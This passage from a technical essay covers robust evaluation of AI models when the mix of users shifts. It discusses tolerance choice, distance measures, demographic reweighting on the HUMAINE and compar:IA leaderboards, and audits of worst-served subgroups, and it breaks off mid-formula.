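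Suppose that the rival that beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.43 in Russian loses to it by 0.10 overall and by 0.20 in English, the rival's worst language. The break-even tolerance is then 0.10/(0.43 + 0.20) ≈ 0.16. A company that expects to add a few Polish customers can ignore the possibility of a shift that large, but one that expects a year of drift like ChatGPT's can't. The company has to judge only one number, the size of the shift, and doesn't need a forecast. However, noise in the margins makes the break-even tolerance uncertain. With a standard error of 0.11 on the overall margin, as for the most disputed pair, it could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.5.

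For a short list of finished models, this is the best place to start, because it often makes an exact tolerance unnecessary. If one model stays ahead up to ρ = 0.6, its developer doesn't need to know whether the right tolerance is 0.1 or 0.3.

An evaluator can also report the curve of worst-case performance against ρ and let the reader choose the tolerance. This requires the fewest assumptions, but whoever runs a public leaderboard still has to rank some model first. Blanchet and colleagues suggest treating the fall in the curve as an insurance premium. The decision maker decides how much performance they will give up, then picks the largest tolerance at which the best worst-case value has fallen by no more than that amount.

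The premium calculated this way overstates the loss if the population doesn't change. In the first example, the best worst-case value starts at 0.72. With a budget of 0.01, the rule picks model A, because the curve has fallen by 0.01 at ρ = 0.025, where A is still the better model. But model B scores only 0.01 lower than A on the observed mixture, which is within the budget, and it would have protected against much larger shifts. With a budget of 0.02, the rule picks B at ρ ≈ 0.17. Comparing each candidate's loss on the observed mixture with its gain at larger tolerances is simpler. In the Michigan data, the rules' ordinary value hardly changed as the training radius grew to 0.4, while their worst-case value at a radius of 0.2 improved until the training radius reached 0.2.

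An evaluator without group labels can instead derive a tolerance from the size of the smallest group worth protecting.

These methods suggest a ρ of about 0.2 for a company that wants to use LMArena's language votes for a broad, growing service, or more if it is entering new markets. At 0.2, Russian speakers could grow from 9.5% to 29.5% of the population. The lottery that Khalaf and colleagues computed at ρ = 1 trades some win rate in English and Polish for protection against a population of only Russian speakers, which such a company is unlikely to face.

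### Other ways to measure distance

A tolerance of 0.2 means different things under different distances. Besides total variation, common choices are

Kullback–Leibler: Σₖ wₖ log(wₖ/w0ₖ)

chi-square: ½ Σₖ (wₖ − w0ₖ)²/w0ₖ

and a cap on how many times larger any group's share can become. Mo and colleagues, in their work on treatment rules, show that chi-square and the growth cap belong to one family, which limits the average of some power of the ratio wₖ/w0ₖ. Chi-square uses the second power and the growth cap is the limit for very high powers. Kullback–Leibler is the limit as the power falls to 1. The growth cap is the ambiguity set that Oren and colleagues used for topics.

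ChatGPT's topic data show how much the choice matters. Set each radius so that the ambiguity set is just large enough to contain the mixture a year later. The sets then allow multimedia and writing to grow by very different amounts:

| Distance | Radius | Highest share of multimedia (observed: 2%) | Highest share of writing (observed: 36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.19 | 21% | 55% |
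| Kullback–Leibler | 0.13 | 12% | 61% |
| Chi-square | 0.15 | 10% | 62% |
| Growth cap | factor of 3.5 | 7% | 100% |

Total variation gives small groups the most room to grow, the growth cap gives them the least, and Kullback–Leibler and chi-square are in between. A growth cap loose enough to allow multimedia's actual growth also allows a population that does nothing but write. Kullback–Leibler and chi-square are sensible choices when an evaluation has many small groups with noisy scores. But new features can multiply a rare use several times within months, so the extra room under total variation is defensible for AI products.

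Unlike the three alternatives, total variation can add a group that has no share in the observed mixture. This is little help in practice, because the evaluator would have no scores for that group. The advantage of Kullback–Leibler is that it can measure changes in the shares and changes in behaviour within groups on one scale and add them together, as in the Michigan study. A total variation tolerance on shares covers only changes in the shares, so Blanchet and colleagues' 0.2 is not directly comparable with a ρ for LMArena.

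Unlike the distances above, Wasserstein distance takes into account which groups resemble each other. It uses a distance between every pair of groups, multiplies each share of the population moved by the distance it moves, and takes the smallest total that turns one mixture into the other. Suppose Polish and Russian are 0.5 apart and every other pair is 1 apart. A tolerance of 0.1 would then allow all the Polish speakers, 13% of the population, to become Russian speakers, but only 10% of the population to move from English to Russian. If every pair is 1 apart, Wasserstein distance is the same as total variation. The pairwise distances can reflect real knowledge, such as which markets a company plans to enter, but somebody has to choose them all, and the worst mixture depends on those choices.

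## HUMAINE: which groups to protect, and when to reweight instead

A tolerance limits how many people can move between groups, but someone has to define the groups first. The LMArena data left little choice, because the only information about each voter was the language of the prompt. The HUMAINE leaderboard has data on voters' age, ethnicity and politics. It is run by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. Prolific also chose whom to recruit and could reweight the votes to match a known population, which is often a better way to handle a skewed sample than hedging.

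For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then chose a winner or a tie on five questions: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and the overall winner. The study's 119,890 judgments therefore come from about 24,000 comparisons.

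Petrova and colleagues set recruitment targets for 22 groups, or strata: six by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by political affiliation, counting the two countries separately. The strata overlap, since a white Republican aged 60 belongs to three of them, so their shares don't add to one and don't form a mixture. To build an ambiguity set, an evaluator has to use one trait at a time or cross the traits into cells such as white Republicans over 55.

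The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, so the team used an extension called Bradley–Terry–Davidson. For a given voter, model i's advantage over model j is

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + α(uᵢ − uⱼ)

where θ is a model's baseline strength and u is the sum of three adjustments, for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The factor α = 1/√3 keeps the three adjustments together on the scale of one. The probabilities are

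Pr(i wins) = e^η/Z, Pr(tie) = ν/Z, Pr(j wins) = e^−η/Z

with Z = e^η + ν + e^−η. A larger ν means more ties. Between two equally strong models, ν = 0.22 gives a tie rate of 10%, which is the rate the study found for the overall winner. Trust and safety had a tie rate of 65%, which would take a ν of about 3.7. Petrova and colleagues suggest that open-ended conversations often give people no reason to judge safety.

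### Post-stratification by hand

Post-stratification corrects a sample whose groups have the wrong shares. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether adults prefer model X to model Y, but too many of the voters are young (all the numbers are invented):

| Age | Share of votes | Share of adults | X's win rate | Weight per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 50% | 30% | 60% | 0.6 |
| 35–54 | 30% | 30% | 50% | 1 |
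| 55+ | 20% | 40% | 38% | 2 |

The evaluator starts by calculating X's win rate separately in each age group, then looks up each group's share of the adult population and averages the win rates with those shares:

Raw votes: 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 38% = 52.6%

Post-stratified: 0.3 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.4 × 38% = 48.2%

X wins the raw vote, but adults as a whole prefer Y. Y also wins if each vote from someone over 55 counts twice and each vote from someone under 35 counts as 0.6 of a vote. This reweighting, called post-stratification, replaces the observed mixture w0 with a target mixture, which here is 0.20 away in total variation distance.

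The unequal weights reduce precision somewhat. The earlier formula for the average squared weight gives σ² = 1.28, so 1,000 weighted votes provide about as much precision as 780 unweighted ones.

The method also assumes that the voters in each group are typical of that group. People over 55 who take paid online studies are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age, and weighting by age can't correct for that.

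HUMAINE's leaderboard applies the same idea to strengths instead of win rates. It takes each model's baseline strength and adds the model's average adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, each weighted by population shares. Because the adjustments are added together, the team needed only the share of each age group and each ethnic group, not the share of every combination. Petrova and colleagues describe the weights as census data, but neither country's census records political party, so the weights for politics must come from another source.

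### Age divided users most

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and DeepSeek V3 second. Under the statistical model, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% posterior probability of being the best model, given the votes.

Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by averaging how many places a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini did better with older users, ranking first among them in both countries.

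Ranks make these differences look larger than they are. From third place down, many models had overlapping credible intervals, so a small change in preferences could move a model several places. But the strata had similar numbers of votes, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain why age shifted ranks twice as much as ethnicity. According to Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* (2025), which announced an earlier version of the results, demographic differences did not fundamentally alter the top of the ranking. A company serving all adults could have picked Gemini without hedging against a different mix of users, but one serving American students had a reason to look at Magistral.

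A later ranking in Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers votes through June 2026, places Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fifth of 51 models.

### How partial pooling helps small groups

HUMAINE doesn't estimate each group's preferences from that group's votes alone. It uses partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average for everyone, and pulls harder when the group has few votes. A simple version for win rates is

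estimate = b × (the group's own win rate) + (1 − b) × (the overall win rate)

b = τ²/(τ² + s²)

where τ is how much true win rates typically vary between groups and s is the sampling error in this group.

Suppose two models tie overall, but one wins only 4 of their 14 Russian votes (29%), a typical number of votes for a pair in the LMArena data. The sampling error is about 13 points. If true win rates typically vary by 5 points between languages, then b = 0.12 and the partially pooled estimate is 47%. With 1,400 votes and the same win rate, it would be 30%. Partial pooling would therefore have removed much of the noise that made some models look terrible in languages with few votes.

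HUMAINE learns τ from the votes, separately for each trait and question. If age groups disagree consistently, τ for age grows and the age adjustments can be larger. Before using any votes, HUMAINE assumes that adjustments are small, typically changing a win rate by about 2 points.

Partial pooling treats the groups as variations on a common average, so a small group with unusual preferences gets an estimate too close to everyone else's. If Russian speakers really preferred the rival by 71 to 29, 14 votes would still give an estimate of around 47%. This is a good tradeoff for a leaderboard of the whole population, where small groups count for little. It is riskier for a worst-case guarantee, because pooling most changes the estimates for the small, unusual groups that the guarantee is meant to protect. An evaluator can reduce this risk by drawing many plausible sets of preferences from the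 statistical model and checking the lottery on each, instead of relying on the pooled averages.

HUMAINE also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up, so being over 55 changes a Democrat's preferences in the same way as a Republican's. Petrova and colleagues tested this on tie rates, which measure how often people can't choose between two models. Interactions between two traits accounted for 7% of the variation between cells for age and politics in the US, and 50% for politics and ethnicity in the UK. Some of the UK variation is probably noise, since the smallest cell, Black supporters of Reform UK, had 26 observations, which gives a tie rate a standard error of about 6 points. More fundamentally, tie rates don't show which model people prefer, so two groups can have the same tie rate while preferring opposite models.

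### Robust lotteries by ethnicity and politics

Khalaf and colleagues also computed robust lotteries on a later HUMAINE release with 33 models. They grouped voters by ethnicity and, in a separate analysis, by politics. As in the LMArena data, raising ρ improved the held-out win rate for the worst-served ethnic groups and modestly lowered it for the best-served.

Khalaf and colleagues didn't use age to form groups, although the data included it and it had divided users most. They kept only 15 models so that each group had enough comparisons, which excluded Magistral Medium and DeepSeek V3. The political analysis covered Democrats, Republicans, American independents and Labour supporters. Conservatives, Liberal Democrats, Greens and Reform UK supporters were outside the ambiguity set, so even ρ = 1 gave them no protection.

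The vote counts also overstate the evidence. The smallest ethnic group had 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each pair of models. The full release had 174,000 votes, but Prolific counted only 50,769 decisive comparisons several months later, so the larger figure almost certainly counts each of a participant's five answers as a vote. These answers are far from independent. Prolific found that one factor, roughly which model the person liked, accounts for 65% of their variance. If Khalaf and colleagues used all five answers and split them at random into training and test votes, the test votes would often come from conversations also used to compute the lottery.

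### Protection stops at the groups one has drawn

Models X and Y show what can go wrong when an evaluator groups users by the wrong trait. Suppose every ethnic group has the same age mix as the adult population, and ethnicity itself doesn't affect preferences. Y then wins 51.8% of votes against X in every ethnic group. An evaluator who sets ρ = 1 over ethnicity finds that Y alone guarantees at least 50% against either model on every possible mixture of ethnic groups. But if all the users turn out to be under 35, Y wins only 40% against X.

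A trait is worth protecting if preferences differ between its groups and those groups' shares of users might change. The worst-case formula accounts for these two conditions through the spread across groups and ρ, respectively. For a product aimed at the general public, age is a better first choice than ethnicity, based on HUMAINE's results. However, the trait with the biggest measured differences will often be the noisiest one. An evaluator can avoid selecting a trait for its noise by using half of the votes to choose the trait and the other half to compute the lottery.

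Crossing every trait would avoid having to choose, but the votes soon run out. HUMAINE's 28 models form 378 pairs:

| Groups | Comparisons in a typical group | Comparisons per pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | about 24,000 | 63 |
| One trait, such as Americans over 55 | 1,848 to 2,636 | 5 to 7 |
| Two traits crossed | 400 to 650 | 1 to 2 |
| Three traits crossed | 105 | 0.3 |

Petrova and colleagues left interactions out of their statistical model partly for this reason. Fitting one strength per model, instead of a separate margin for each pair, makes small groups usable because 28 models then need only 28 estimates. But it assumes that preferences within each group are transitive, an assumption that margin matrices were meant to avoid.

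Even with perfect data, splitting groups more finely at the same ρ can also lower the guaranteed win rate, but never raise it. Any mixture of age groups within ρ of the observed one corresponds to a mixture of finer cells that is also within ρ, so splitting only adds mixtures to the ambiguity set.

The traits recorded in the data may not be the important ones. Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in how individuals judge models, including which qualities they weigh and how readily they pick a winner. Small differences between individuals can still change a group's ranking. Prolific reports that the DeepSeek models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while the reverse is true of the Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models. In the example of X and Y, age determines which model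 wins but explains only about 3% of the variance in individual votes.

Prolific found much larger differences when it sorted votes by style of judgment. In some votes, the voter preferred one model on nearly everything. In others, a single quality such as communication style decided the result, or the voter chose a model despite preferring the other on some quality. Win rates in the most-compared pairs differed by 25 to 40 points between these styles.

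These styles can't yet serve as groups for a robust lottery. Prolific infers the style from the vote, so a model known for good writing will win many of the votes decided by writing. To use the styles as groups, an evaluator would need to know a user's style before the vote. This may be possible, because people tend to repeat their style in later comparisons. Prolific is now giving past participants psychological questionnaires to see whether the answers predict their style.

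### When to reweight and when to hedge

Reweighting suits an evaluator who knows the target population. A company with an established service can use its own user records, and a public agency that must serve every resident can reasonably use the census. A robust choice suits an evaluator who has little idea who the users will be. Probably the most common case is an evaluator who has some idea of the mix, and who can reweight to the best available forecast and allow a tolerance around it. The linear program for robust lotteries accepts any reference mixture, so this needs no new method.

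The best lottery over X and Y depends on what the company knows:

| What the company knows about its users | Lottery | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| They match the voters | X 100% | 50% |
| They match the adult population | Y 100% | 50% |
| They are within 0.20 of the adult population | Y 70%, X 30% | 48.2% |
| Nothing | Y 55%, X 45% | 44.5% |

The centre of the ambiguity set matters as much as its size. If the set is centred on the voters' age mix, with the same tolerance of 0.20, the lottery becomes 80% X and 20% Y. If 60% of users then turn out to be over 55 and 10% under 35, this lottery wins only 45.1% of votes against Y, while the lottery from the set centred on the adult population wins 48.2%.

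Without reweighting, the observed mixture in a stratified study such as HUMAINE is a poor centre for the set of population mixtures, because it reflects recruitment targets. Each of the four political groups in Khalaf and colleagues' analysis had between 21% and 28% of the votes, mainly because Prolific had aimed for strata of similar size. No real service has this mix of users, so allowing only small deviations from it protects against the wrong populations.

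Census shares describe residents, many of whom don't use chatbots. Usage can also change much faster than the population, as the growing share of French ChatGPT messages from people over 35 showed. A company has to decide whether to count people or messages, since a few heavy users can send most of the messages. The census is a useful starting point for a service that hopes to reach everyone, but the evaluation needs a separate tolerance around census shares.

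### compar:IA: voters who can't be reweighted

Some evaluations collect too little information about their voters to protect specific groups or to reweight. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government site where anyone can compare two unnamed models. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its prompts were in French. To make taking part easy and protect privacy, the site requires no account and doesn't ask about age, education or occupation.

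The voters are volunteers, and Termignon and colleagues think people already interested in AI are over-represented among them. Many come through schools and universities, and science, technology and education make up 32% of prompt topics. Professional use is probably under-represented, because the site may publish any prompt and people hesitate to paste in confidential work. Termignon and colleagues have no data on the voters, so they can't weight the votes to correct these imbalances. They call the site's Bradley–Terry leaderboard indicative rather than definitive.

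The mixture may soon change sharply. Pix, a French platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. If one in ten students voted once, they would add 150,000 votes to the existing 250,000, more than a third of the new total. The leaderboard could then change even if the models and each person's tastes stayed the same, and nobody could tell from the votes how much of the change came from the students.

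An evaluator could still reweight by what the site records, such as topic. Matching the mix of topics to that of a general-purpose chatbot would reduce the influence of homework, but it would not make students' votes on cooking or travel representative of other people's. Termignon and colleagues are considering optional questions about users' backgrounds, which would allow some reweighting, although those who answer may again be unusual. Without labels for users' backgrounds, the remaining option is to protect every subgroup above a chosen size, whoever its members are.

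## Audits without group labels: every subgroup above a given size

An evaluator without group labels can still ask how badly a model serves the worst-served subgroup of at least a given size. An early version of this idea concerned online services that retrain their models on data from current users. If a model serves some people badly, they leave, so the next training set contains fewer of them and the next model serves them worse. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) analysed this loop and proposed a way to stop it without knowing who belongs to which group.

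### When badly served users leave

In their model, the number of users in group k changes from one round to the next according to

users next round = users now × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

One of their examples shows that a small imbalance between groups can start the loop. The service has to pick a single number θ. Half of its users want −1, the other half want 1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from θ to the number they want. Minimizing the average loss gives θ = 0, so everyone has a loss of 1. If ν = e^(−loss), 37% of each group stay. Suppose one group then reaches 51% by chance. The best θ moves to 0.02, which lowers the larger group's loss to 0.96 and raises the smaller group's to 1.04. If both groups keep attracting equal numbers of newcomers, the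 larger group's lead grows by about 10% per round at first. Eventually, θ approaches the larger group's number, the smaller group's loss approaches 4, and fewer than 2% of its members stay from one round to the next.

Hashimoto and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulated classification task with two groups of equal size. Ordinary training served both groups well at first, but in most runs one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds.

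The loop makes it harder to choose a tolerance, because the future mix of users depends partly on which model the company picks. Later papers study this loop in recommender systems. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates a balanced population that becomes skewed as users who receive no recommendation leave. *Stay or Stray* (2026) proves that a recommender can retain two groups if their features differ enough for it to tell them apart.

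### A radius from the smallest group's share

To stop the loop, Hashimoto and colleagues train each model against a worst case. If a group makes up a share α of the population, no kind of data point can be more than 1/α times as common in the group as in the whole population, because the group is part of that population. This limits how far the group's distribution can be from the overall one, even when nobody knows who its members are.

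They measure the distance by chi-square, without the factor of ½ used earlier. Let L be how many times as common a data point is in the group as in the population. The distance is the average of (L − 1)² over the population. Since L lies between 0 and 1/α, the distance for a group with α no larger than ½ is at most

r = (1/α − 1)²

If α is the smallest group's share, the ball of radius r contains every group. The worst average loss over the ball is therefore an upper bound on every group's loss. The developer only has to supply a lower bound on the smallest share.

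This radius is much larger than necessary. Because L averages 1, the distance, which is the average of (L − 1)², equals the average of L² minus 1. L² is at most L/α, so the distance is at most 1/α − 1. For a group with 10% of users, that gives a radius of 9 instead of 81. The worst-case loss over a ball of radius r is at most the average loss plus √r standard deviations, so the smaller radius reduces the added term from nine standard deviations to three. Some of the method's pessimism therefore comes from a loose proof and is easy to remove.

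In training, the method ignores data points whose loss is below a threshold and minimizes the average squared excess over that threshold for the others, so the points with the highest loss count most. In the simulated task, it kept accuracy at about 80% in both groups. When one group made up only 1% of the data, accuracy in that group was 75%.

The method can't distinguish a badly served group from mislabelled or malicious data points, since both have high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not be the ones who have suffered discrimination.

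### The autocomplete experiment

They also tested the method on people. They trained word-prediction models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. For each of five shares of African-American English (10%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%), they trained one model in the ordinary way and one robustly. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, using suggestions from one of the ten models. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system for their own writing. There were 1,000 responses, 50 for each combination of model and dialect.

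The researchers used these answers to estimate how satisfaction and retention depend on the training mix, then simulated the loop. Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%, while the majority's figures fell slightly. The results are encouraging, but the departures were simulated, and the workers may not have spoken the dialect they typed.

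Under robust training, the minority was more satisfied than the majority. The workers' comments suggest that they cared more about having slang completed well than common words. The training loss was therefore an imperfect measure of what users wanted, and a bound on a group's loss doesn't guarantee that the group will be satisfied.

### The worst subgroup of a finished model

A company choosing among finished models needs an audit instead of a training method. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, provide one. The evaluator picks a minimum share α and a set of attributes Z, such as age, region and prompt length. For people with the same attributes, the conditional loss μ(Z) is their average loss. The audit estimates

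W(α) = the highest average of μ(Z) in any subgroup that has a share of at least α and is defined by Z

If μ(Z) is known, finding this subgroup is easy. Put everyone in order of μ(Z) and take the worst α. W(α) is the average over these people, which is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) that Oren and colleagues applied to topics. The same number comes from a formula called the dual:

W(α) = min over η of [ η + (1/α) × average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0) ]

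Suppose there are ten users, each representing a tenth of the population, with conditional losses of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60. The average is 0.20. With α = 0.2, the worst subgroup consists of the last two users, so W(0.2) = 0.50. The dual gives the same answer:

| η | Average excess over η | η + average excess / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
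| 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The dual replaces a search over subgroups with a search over one number, η. Every η gives an upper bound on W(α), so a poor choice can overstate W(α) but never understate it. The formula also works when α doesn't correspond to a whole number of users. For example, at α = 0.25, the worst subgroup contains the last two users and half of the user before them, and W(0.25) = 0.45.

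The minimum share α sets the tolerance for shifts in the user mix. As with topic CVaR, α = 0.2 allows for a shift of up to 0.8, far more than the shift of about 0.2 in ChatGPT's topics over a year. The audit is therefore too pessimistic for predicting the average loss over next year's users. If the worst-served fifth in the example grew to two fifths, with the rest shrinking in proportion, the average loss would rise from 0.20 to 0.275, well below the audit's figure of 0.50. But the worst-served fifth already have an average loss of 0.50, so that is the right number for a company that wants to serve every sizeable subgroup well.

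Li and colleagues suggest choosing α based on the sizes of known groups. In a data set on the blood thinner warfarin, they divided patients aged 50 or over by race, and the smallest of these groups made up 5% of all patients. An α of 5% protects that group and every other subgroup of the same size, including ones nobody has thought of. Evaluators can also start from the highest loss they would accept and find the smallest α at which W(α) stays below it. With a limit of 0.45, the ten-user example gives α = 0.25, so every subgroup with at least a quarter of the users is within the limit. As with the break-even tolerance, the evaluator can then wait until the results are in before choosing α.

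### Estimating a loss that nobody observes

In real data, μ(Z) is unknown because each person usually contributes a single loss and, with many attributes, everyone's Z may be different. To estimate W(α), Li and colleagues therefore train a model on part of the data to predict the loss from Z. On the rest of the data, they flag the fraction α of people with the highest predicted losses and apply the dual to the predictions. To correct for prediction errors, they add the average difference between the actual and predicted losses of the flagged people. Finally, they swap the parts of the data and average the results, so that everyone's data is used for both training and estimation.

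The correction adds the average difference between the flagged people's actual and predicted losses to their average predicted loss, which gives their average actual loss. Apart from small differences in the threshold, the audit therefore measures how the finished model performed on the people flagged by the loss model, which was not trained on their losses.

The loss model determines who gets flagged, so its errors affect the estimate. If it flags the users with losses of 0.60 and 0.25 in the ten-user example and misses the one with 0.40, the estimate is 0.425 instead of 0.50. If its predictions are useless, it flags users at random, and the estimate is the overall average of 0.20. Sampling noise aside, flagging the wrong users can only make the estimate too low. A low estimate can therefore mean that the finished model serves every subgroup well, or that the evaluator couldn't predict which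 users it serves badly. It is worth trying several loss models and checking how well each predicts losses on new data.

Li and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, provided that the loss model's error falls faster than n^(−1/3). They also give finite-sample bounds with the loss model's error in the numerator and α in the denominator, so the bounds are very conservative at small α. If the best available loss model has a typical error of 0.01, that error alone adds up to 0.40 to the bound at α = 5%. One of the bounds allows large neural networks as loss models, because it depends on how well the network predicts new losses and not on its size.

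Small subgroups require more data to audit, even with perfect predictions. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper on AI agents that revise their own supporting software, shows that in the worst case, any method's error in estimating a CVaR from n observations is at least on the order of 1/√(αn). At α = 5%, an evaluator may need about 20 times as much data as for an ordinary average.

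### What the audits found

The right dose of warfarin can differ between patients by a factor of ten. Earlier researchers found that a simple linear model predicted doses about as well on average as more complicated models. Li and colleagues checked whether this also held for the worst-served patients, using records of 4,788 people and all the recorded features as Z. The linear model matched random forests and boosted trees at every subgroup size down to 5%. But all the models did badly on the worst-served 5%, with losses up to six times the average.

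As with topics and transplant centres, the high loss may only mean that some patients' doses are hard to predict, and the similar results of four different models suggest this. An evaluator with two finished models can run the audit on the difference between their losses to find the largest average lead that one has over the other in any subgroup of share α. With more models, a model's worst-case regret over subgroups is the largest such lead that any rival has over it.

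The second audit was a test of foresight. Four image classifiers had to recognise 62 kinds of land use in satellite photographs. Li and colleagues audited them on photographs from 2003 to 2013, defining subgroups by location, date, cloud cover and, in one version, the true category. They then compared the results with the models' performance on photographs from 2016 to 2018. In the table, lower losses are better:

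| Model | Accuracy, 2003–2013 | Loss, 2003–2013 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Loss in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 59% | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

The DenseNet with invariant training, a method meant to make a model rely on patterns that hold everywhere, had the lowest average loss on the older photographs. CLIP WiSE-FT did better in the audit because its loss rose much less in small subgroups, and it also performed best on the later photographs. In Africa, the worst region for all four models, its accuracy was 38%, compared with 31% to 33% for the others. This result supports the audit, but it is one comparison of four models, and Li and colleagues included CLIP because earlier studies had already found it robust.

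This kind of audit finds a set of badly served people but doesn't describe who they are. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, added a step that does. They built a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, and audited it on 60,998 hospital stays with 91 attributes. They measured performance by the chance that the model gives a patient who deteriorated a higher risk than one who didn't, which was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. A rule-learning program then searched the worst tenth for short descriptions and produced 13 subgroups. The model did worst, at 0.81, on 562 patients with both anaemia and nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 descriptions combine two attributes, so checking one attribute at a time would have missed them.

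Naming the subgroup let the researchers add training data from patients with anaemia and lung disease, which improved the model for those patients and overall.

Searching through many combinations of attributes also produces false alarms. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul and Jalihal (2026) criticise audits that flag a subgroup whenever its disparity exceeds that of each attribute alone. If being old adds 2 points to a user's error rate and living in the countryside adds 3, these audits flag old people in the countryside for their 5 extra points, even though the attributes act independently. Rahul and Jalihal instead compare each subgroup's disparity with the one expected if the attributes acted independently. Across 13 open language models and 738 subgroups of invented Indian users, the usual criterion flagged 7.1% of subgroups on average and theirs flagged 3.0%. Old people in the countryside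 are badly served whether or not a test flags them, so the stricter test is more useful for explaining a disparity than for deciding whether it matters.

### When bad luck looks like a group

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, explain why skipping the loss model and averaging the worst fraction α of the observed losses is too pessimistic. The adversary can then choose people by their outcomes as well as their attributes, so people who were merely unlucky count as a badly served group.

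The invented votes on models X and Y from the discussion of HUMAINE show how large the difference can be. X won 52.6% of all the votes but only 38% of those from people over 55, who made up 20% of the voters. The lowest win rate for X in any subgroup with at least 20% of voters depends on how the adversary can choose its members:

| The adversary chooses voters by | Lowest win rate for X |
|---|---|
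| Age | 38% |
| An attribute unrelated to their votes | 52.6% |
| The votes themselves | 0% |

In the last row, the adversary picks a fifth of the voters from among those who preferred Y. These people may have nothing in common beyond that vote. The same procedure also gives Y a win rate of 0%, so it can't help choose between the models.

The method of Hashimoto and colleagues has this problem because its chi-square ball lets the adversary reweight individual data points. Duchi and colleagues later gave an example in which this defeats the purpose of robust training. A straight line through the origin has to fit two groups. The majority, 85% of the data, lies to the right and is very noisy, while the minority lies to the left and has no noise. Ordinary training fits the majority and gives the minority a higher average loss. When the adversary can choose individual points, it mostly picks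 noisy ones from the majority, so training still neglects the minority. The adversary picks the minority if it can choose only by position.

Duchi and colleagues found the same difference in real data. They trained models on records of criminal defendants to predict reoffending, then measured the error for the worse-served group in each of seven two-way splits, such as Black and non-Black defendants. Choosing individual outcomes raised this error by 1 to 11 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Choosing by attributes lowered it by about 1 to 3 points in six splits and didn't help in the seventh, between young defendants and the rest.

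Both methods did better than ordinary training at predicting people's ratings of how similar two words are. On the worst 5% of word pairs, ordinary training did little better than chance. The method that chooses individual ratings nearly halved the error there, and the method that chooses word pairs reduced it further. Each pair had ratings from 13 people, so the researchers could average out disagreements between raters and measure the conditional loss directly. Collecting several ratings per item is a good alternative to a loss model for evaluators who can afford it.

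Sometimes an evaluator cares about severe errors even when they result from bad luck. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) averages the worst individual losses, so a large mass of severe errors counts whether it is spread over many kinds of cases or concentrated in one. This suits a system whose rare failures do great harm. For questions about the mix of users, it is better to choose subgroups by attributes such as age or language, because future populations can differ in these but can't consist of people selected for their bad luck.

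### Traits missing from the data

As with the groups in HUMAINE, choosing by attributes can't reveal differences along traits that nobody recorded. This is why the second row of the table shows only the overall win rate. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that training for the worst labelled group has the same limit.

Duchi and colleagues allow for unrecorded traits by assuming that these traits change the expected loss of people with the same recorded attributes by at most δ. The worst subgroup's loss can then rise by at most δ. In the ten-user example, a δ of 0.05 raises the bound on W(0.2) from 0.50 to 0.55. At δ = 0, the adversary in their training method can choose only by recorded attributes. As δ grows, the method approaches the one that lets the adversary choose individual outcomes.

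In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) work out what such an allowance should depend on. They consider an evaluator who has scores for texts from one population but only unscored texts from the target population. The standard adjustment gives more weight to scored texts that resemble the target texts, and combines these weights with a model that predicts the loss. The estimate is correct if either the weights or the predictions are correct. But both rely on a numerical representation of the text, which leaves out facts about the writer and may lose some of the content.

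Their bound is

worst-case loss = adjusted estimate + c × (C_Y × σ) × (C_D × ν)

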